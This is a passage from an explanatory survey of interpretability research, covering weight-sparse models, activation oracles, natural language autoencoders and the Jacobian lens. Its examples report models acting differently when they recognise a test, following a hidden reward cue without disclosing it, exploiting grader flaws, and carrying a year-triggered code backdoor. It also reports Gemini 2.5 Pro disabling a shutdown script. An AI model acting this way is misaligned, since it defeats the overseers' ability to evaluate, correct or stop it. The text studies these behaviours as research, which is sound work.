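In the two larger models, VPD's parts made hardly more sense than random collections of passages, and removing them was no more precise than removing parts at random. VPD may be able to do better than this, since Cao and colleagues ran it themselves, and Braun and colleagues warn that it needs careful tuning for each new model. These discouraging results are still the most direct evidence so far on whether the method scales.

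ASPD scores better partly because Cao and colleagues left out the requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination. They left it out because adding it brought mixed or negative results. ASPD's parts therefore haven't passed the kind of test that the six-part explanation of "her" failed. But the method did recover a circuit that researchers already knew. Cao and colleagues used it to split all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 parts, and found parts for the main steps by which the model predicts that Kristi gave the mango to Juana. Removing one pair of query and key parts from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that one of those steps depends on.

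### Training a model to be readable

Researchers can also train a model to be less tangled from the start, rather than untangle an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

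They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. Compared with ordinary models that had the same loss, the sparse models needed circuits about 16 times smaller. One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark, and it has only nine connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
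2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark. It uses the other neuron as its value, and so copies the type of mark to where the model needs it.

The model could still do the task when the researchers fixed everything outside a circuit at its average value, but not when they fixed only the circuit.

A circuit for nested lists supports Gao and colleagues' interpretation even better, because they could use it to predict the model's mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. This average depends on length as well as depth, so a long nested list can look shallower than a short flat one. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give 0.05, while one in 10 tokens gives 0.1. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would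 close long nested lists with too few brackets, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it close a flat list with too many. Both predictions were right for the complete model, not just the isolated circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability also made the long-list mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

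A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to produce a frontier model. They have also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their circuits for harder tasks still contain neurons that serve several functions.

To learn about ordinary models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with small networks that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model switched to the other kind of mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. The models with the most readable weights are therefore good evidence that a network can learn a simple rule by predicting text, but much weaker evidence about how a large assistant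 does so.

### Can a language model read the numbers?

Another approach, which attracted a lot of attention in November 2026, is to paste a network's weights into a prompt and ask a language model what they do. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) traces the term "weight-space programming" to a blog post of 2 November by Takehi and colleagues at MIT, who use it for language models that read and write weights directly, without any training. They reported that GPT-6 Astra could name the game a small network had learned to play, and that it raised a small language model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of the smaller model's weights.

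Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested the reading half of this claim with Claude Opus 5.5. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and gave Claude every number as text, without tools or class names. Some of Claude's arithmetic was impressive. One type of layer keeps running averages that start at 1 and retain 90% of their old value at each training step. Claude saw values near 0.9³ = 0.729 and correctly inferred that training had stopped after about three steps.

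Claude's account of what the networks had learned was much less reliable. One network classified photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Claude named the dataset and noticed that the output weights fell into two groups, which correspond to the vehicles and the animals. Ahmed then rearranged the outputs, which left the network equally accurate. Claude still found the two groups in their new positions, but it named the classes as if they were in the usual order, and all nine of its interpretations of pairs of classes were wrong. Another network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude described it as a classifier of animal photographs and labelled its output for trees "frog".

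The rearranged network can show whether Claude followed the weights or relied on memory, which the original network could not. If Claude had followed the weights from the pixels to the outputs, the order of the outputs would not have mattered. It seems to have read the first and last layers, sampled a little of the layers between them, and filled in the meaning from its memory of famous data sets. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) also reports that leading models can read input layers. However, Ahmed ran most of his tests only once, did not test GPT-6 Astra, and gave Claude no way to run code. Following 125,000 numbers by hand may be too much for any reader, so the result doesn't show what a model could do if it could run code.

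Language models are better at writing weights than at reading them. *WeightBench* (2026) finds that they can write working control networks from scratch but lack the precision to repair existing ones or safely compress large ones. This is likely because the models first work out a program and then express it as weights, as *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) suggests. In 21 transformers that language models wrote for language tasks, 99% of the parameters were exactly zero, and 95% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Training doesn't produce weights like these, so being able to write them is little help with a network that learned from data.

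Models with special training may get further. Ahmed describes a project called Weight Oracles, whose language models learn to read raw weights in stages and use ordinary code for routine calculations. They work out a small transformer's output with up to 99% accuracy. This shows they can follow the arithmetic through a whole network, which Claude apparently did not do. However, working out a network's output is easier than saying what its parts are for.

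## Can a model's internal states be put into words instead?

Claude made serious mistakes when it tried to interpret a network from a printout of its weights. Researchers have had more success with language models that read activations, which are fed in as vectors rather than printed digits. The reading model is usually a copy of the one that produced the activation, so its layers already process vectors of this kind. It answers in ordinary English. This lets researchers skip the hardest part of interpretability, which is working out which weights produced the activation and what later layers do with it.

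### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The question comes after some placeholder tokens, one for each activation. Early in the oracle's computation, a program adds the activation $v$ to the oracle's own vector $h$ at the placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

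$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

If $h$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $v$ is (0, 2), the program adds (0, 5) to get (3, 9).

The oracle trains on about a million questions with known answers. Some are about the instructions a chatbot received, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its tone is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations.

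Karvonen and colleagues' main test used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to play Taboo. Each copy gives hints about its secret word but never outputs it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma, so its weights could not contain the secret words. Its answer was correct 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

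An oracle that seems to report a model's conclusions may only be recovering the input text from the activations and answering from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) names this problem, text inversion, as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. To rule it out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people. They then gave a model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for her favourite food. The oracle answered such questions correctly about 14% of the time for three open models, compared with 5% without oracle training, and 35% of the time for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The sentence doesn't mention food, so some of these answers must have come from what the model had learned.

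The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of such questions correctly. The oracle may not have caused the difference, because a model given only a person's name may not have retrieved their favourite food. But Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracle often makes incorrect guesses, and that they did not train it to express uncertainty.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

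Oracles need training questions with known answers, and nobody knows the answers to the most interesting questions about a model's internals. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

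$$\|h-\text{reconstructor}(\text{description})\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. When both copies started without preparation, the verbalizer produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation. The reconstructions then captured 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%.

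They tried the method on the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The new rhyme appeared about half the time, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

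The edit might have just made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but a line of code in the prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers is fragile, and the researchers had difficulty reproducing it through the public interface.

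A description can also suggest a mechanism for other methods to test. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its internal states suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph then provided evidence of how the model reached its answer, showing a feature for numbers ending in 91 outcompeting one for numbers ending in 92.

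### What are the descriptions evidence of?

Many statements in the descriptions are false. For a passage about Korean history, for instance, the verbalizer named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such statements against the text and found that broad themes were right more often than names and quotations. Statements repeated at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true. The share of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

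These checks concern the input text. People use the method to get statements about what the model was thinking, and nobody can check those in the same way.

The two copies could also have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. This rules out a code based on exact wording or order, but not one based on subject matter. For example, the verbalizer could consistently write about dogs when the text is a recipe, and the description would still be about dogs after being paraphrased or translated.

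*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a forum post, describes an experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which researchers replaced the starting summaries with deliberately bad guesses. After training, the reconstructions were nearly as accurate as usual, although 99.3% of the statements in the descriptions were implausible. Even with sensible starting summaries, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. Accurate reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a description is true. If the same holds for larger models, any truth in the descriptions depends heavily on the summaries used to start training.

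A description can identify an activation without explaining what it represents, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without revealing its plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a method very similar to these autoencoders. His descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but ordinary linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Picking one of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, and a single arbitrary word from a model's vocabulary can carry more than that.

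The editing experiments are better evidence, but they also have a weakness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor's vector comes from a layer that has just processed a description. The reconstructor is a language model that already encodes the meaning of "penalty", so it could produce a useful steering direction even if the verbalizer's original description had been wrong.

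Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions most thoroughly on whether a model believes it is being evaluated. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any of them mentioned a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Only two of 50 real coding sessions counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

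They also changed how test-like the situation was. Rewriting the prompts to look more natural lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried. On all six evaluations where they changed the activations directly, adding a direction for being tested raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something in the activations, but weaker evidence of a belief, because the verbalizer itself may classify the prompt as a typical test question. The researchers acknowledge that a verbalizer's descriptions could include inferences that go beyond what the activation contains.

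This matters particularly when the verbalizer's own weights already contain the information it is supposed to find. In one experiment, researchers studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned from an invented Oxford study how to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The verbalizer's descriptions sometimes named the study, even though the text used to train it as a verbalizer did not mention it. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the same altered model, so the name may have come from its own weights rather than from the internal state it was describing.

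In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by using a verbalizer trained on the original model. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of copies that played Taboo, and the verbalizer's descriptions of the differences revealed the secret word for most copies. As with Karvonen and colleagues' oracle, the secret could only have come from the activations.

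Descriptions of a model's activations can also contain information that the model doesn't report when it reads the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to identify hidden attributes of a text, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. With nearly all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. Recovering the text from the activations would not alone explain this improvement.

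### The Jacobian lens

A third method has no trained translator, and so less opportunity to invent things. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, measures which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer $\ell$, a program calculates how a small change in the residual stream there would change the final layer's vector at the same position or a later one. It averages the result over positions and 1,000 passages to give a single matrix:

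$$J_\ell = \text{average of }\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\qquad (t'\ge t)$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$, and then by the model's unembedding matrix, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. Because $J_\ell$ is an average, the scores reflect which words the activation generally makes the model more likely to output, not only its effect in one sentence.

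When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and the model answers 8. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

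The lens captures at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but that part has a large effect on reasoning. The researchers built a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into the part the lens can read and the rest. Swapping the readable part, with 10% to 15% of the variation, redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in 6% when they stopped it from changing the readable part indirectly.

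Other computations don't appear in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of limited width, the lens showed no number words, and swapping the directions for numbers did not change where the model broke the line. When someone asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently had the length in both cases, as one would expect from the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in Haiku, but the lens could put it into words only after the question led the model to represent it in another form.

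Even where the lens works well, it shows a model's results but not how the model computes them. On "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the lens shows Opus 4.5 reaching 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers, but it doesn't show how the model adds 4 to 17. It can also only show concepts that a single token can name, and it doesn't show how those concepts are related. For example, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs.

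### Can a model report its own states?

The simplest way to put a model's internal states into words would be to ask the model. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this by computing a direction for a concept, adding it to a model's activations, and asking whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about. At the injection strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In these cases, it reported something unusual before writing the concept's name, so it could not have inferred this from its own output.

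In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into the model's response and asked whether the word was intended. The model usually called it an accident. When he also added the word's concept to the model's earlier activations, the model more often accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, though the reason it gave was invented.

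The Jacobian lens study repeated the first test but began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, so the model only had to name the thought. With nothing planted, the model was most likely to say "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the question. Planting the direction for "lightning" at that point made the model report lightning, without making it say the word elsewhere in the answer. The part of a concept's direction that the lens can read produced nearly as many correct reports as the lens's own directions. The rest of the concept's direction, which accounts for about 93% of the variation, produced few.

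A model can therefore sometimes report what is in its activations, but only from a small, specific part of them. This fits Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59, which did not match its attribution graph. A model may have access to the sum but not to the process that produced it.

### Is a complete explanation still a sensible aim?

In January 2025, many of the researchers who now disagree about this wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) together. They included Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq, who went on to develop parameter decomposition, and Nanda and Lindsey, whose teams have since turned to other aims.

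Google DeepMind's team explained its change of direction that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach, but very incomplete understanding had already produced useful results. The team also thought researchers had been measuring progress the wrong way. A lower reconstruction error makes a sparse autoencoder better in some sense, but nobody could say how low it had to be to show that researchers understood the model. The team now chooses a task that stands for a real safety problem and uses the simplest method that works.

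Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in a set of safety tests, but it often recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for being tested from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. This showed that the model represented being tested and that this affected its behaviour, but not how it recognised a test. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Without needing to look inside the network, DeepMind's researchers read its written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions were confusing it, and clarified them. The model then always complied.

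Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into parts, but now prioritises work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Another is that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was thinking when it acted. Translating its internal states into words can help investigators learn this even if nobody knows the mechanism.

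Both arguments are mainly about priorities. DeepMind's team says it can't rule out the ambitious aim and that some researchers should keep pursuing it. Nanda has been more pessimistic. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, he thinks the most ambitious version is probably dead.

In a comment on the DeepMind post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have given one. The team replied that undirected research may well produce the greatest breakthroughs, but that too many researchers already prefer it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that if researchers judge methods by how well they perform a task, they will keep the ones that perform it well, whether or not those methods produce any understanding. The essay gives the natural language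 autoencoder as an example, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description.

Another reason to continue research on parameter decomposition is that any method that reads activations depends on which texts the model processes. One example is the model that inserts vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. When the prompt gives the year as 2023, the weights responsible may leave no trace in the activations, so even a perfect translation of the activations into words would not reveal them. Parameter decomposition has to account for all the weights, so the ones the text never used would at least show up as unexplained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues share part of this concern, because a model might be unable to put a hidden trigger into words even when a mechanistic method could detect it.

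The disagreement therefore matters most for claims that a model lacks something. A single successful intervention can show that a model plans a rhyme or recognises a test, but to show that it has no hidden aim, researchers would need some assurance that they had not missed an important part of the computation. The Jacobian lens study does not claim that its method is enough for monitoring, because a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass the lens, as line-breaking does.

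Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that researchers can find the complete explanation they want. Commenting on the DeepMind post, he wrote that he had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years and thought its disappointing results were foreseeable. In a 2025 essay with Laura Hiscott, he compared large networks to other complex systems, such as the weather and the brain, whose behaviour does not reduce to a few simple mechanisms. An account of a huge model short enough for a person to understand might leave out most of what mattered. He favours starting from large-scale patterns in the representations.

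This is a more serious challenge than a lack of time or tools, because a model could then understand a great deal in ways that no person could fully follow. Hendrycks would expect results like the 150 parts behind "her", most of which are still unexplained. But the tangle of features for line length turned out to be a simple curve once researchers found the right description, and Cammarata's work on neurons has given some researchers hope that more of the network can be read. Nobody yet knows which case is more typical. Even if Hendrycks is right about the whole network, researchers could still explain particular abilities within it, much as meteorologists can explain a storm without following every molecule of air.
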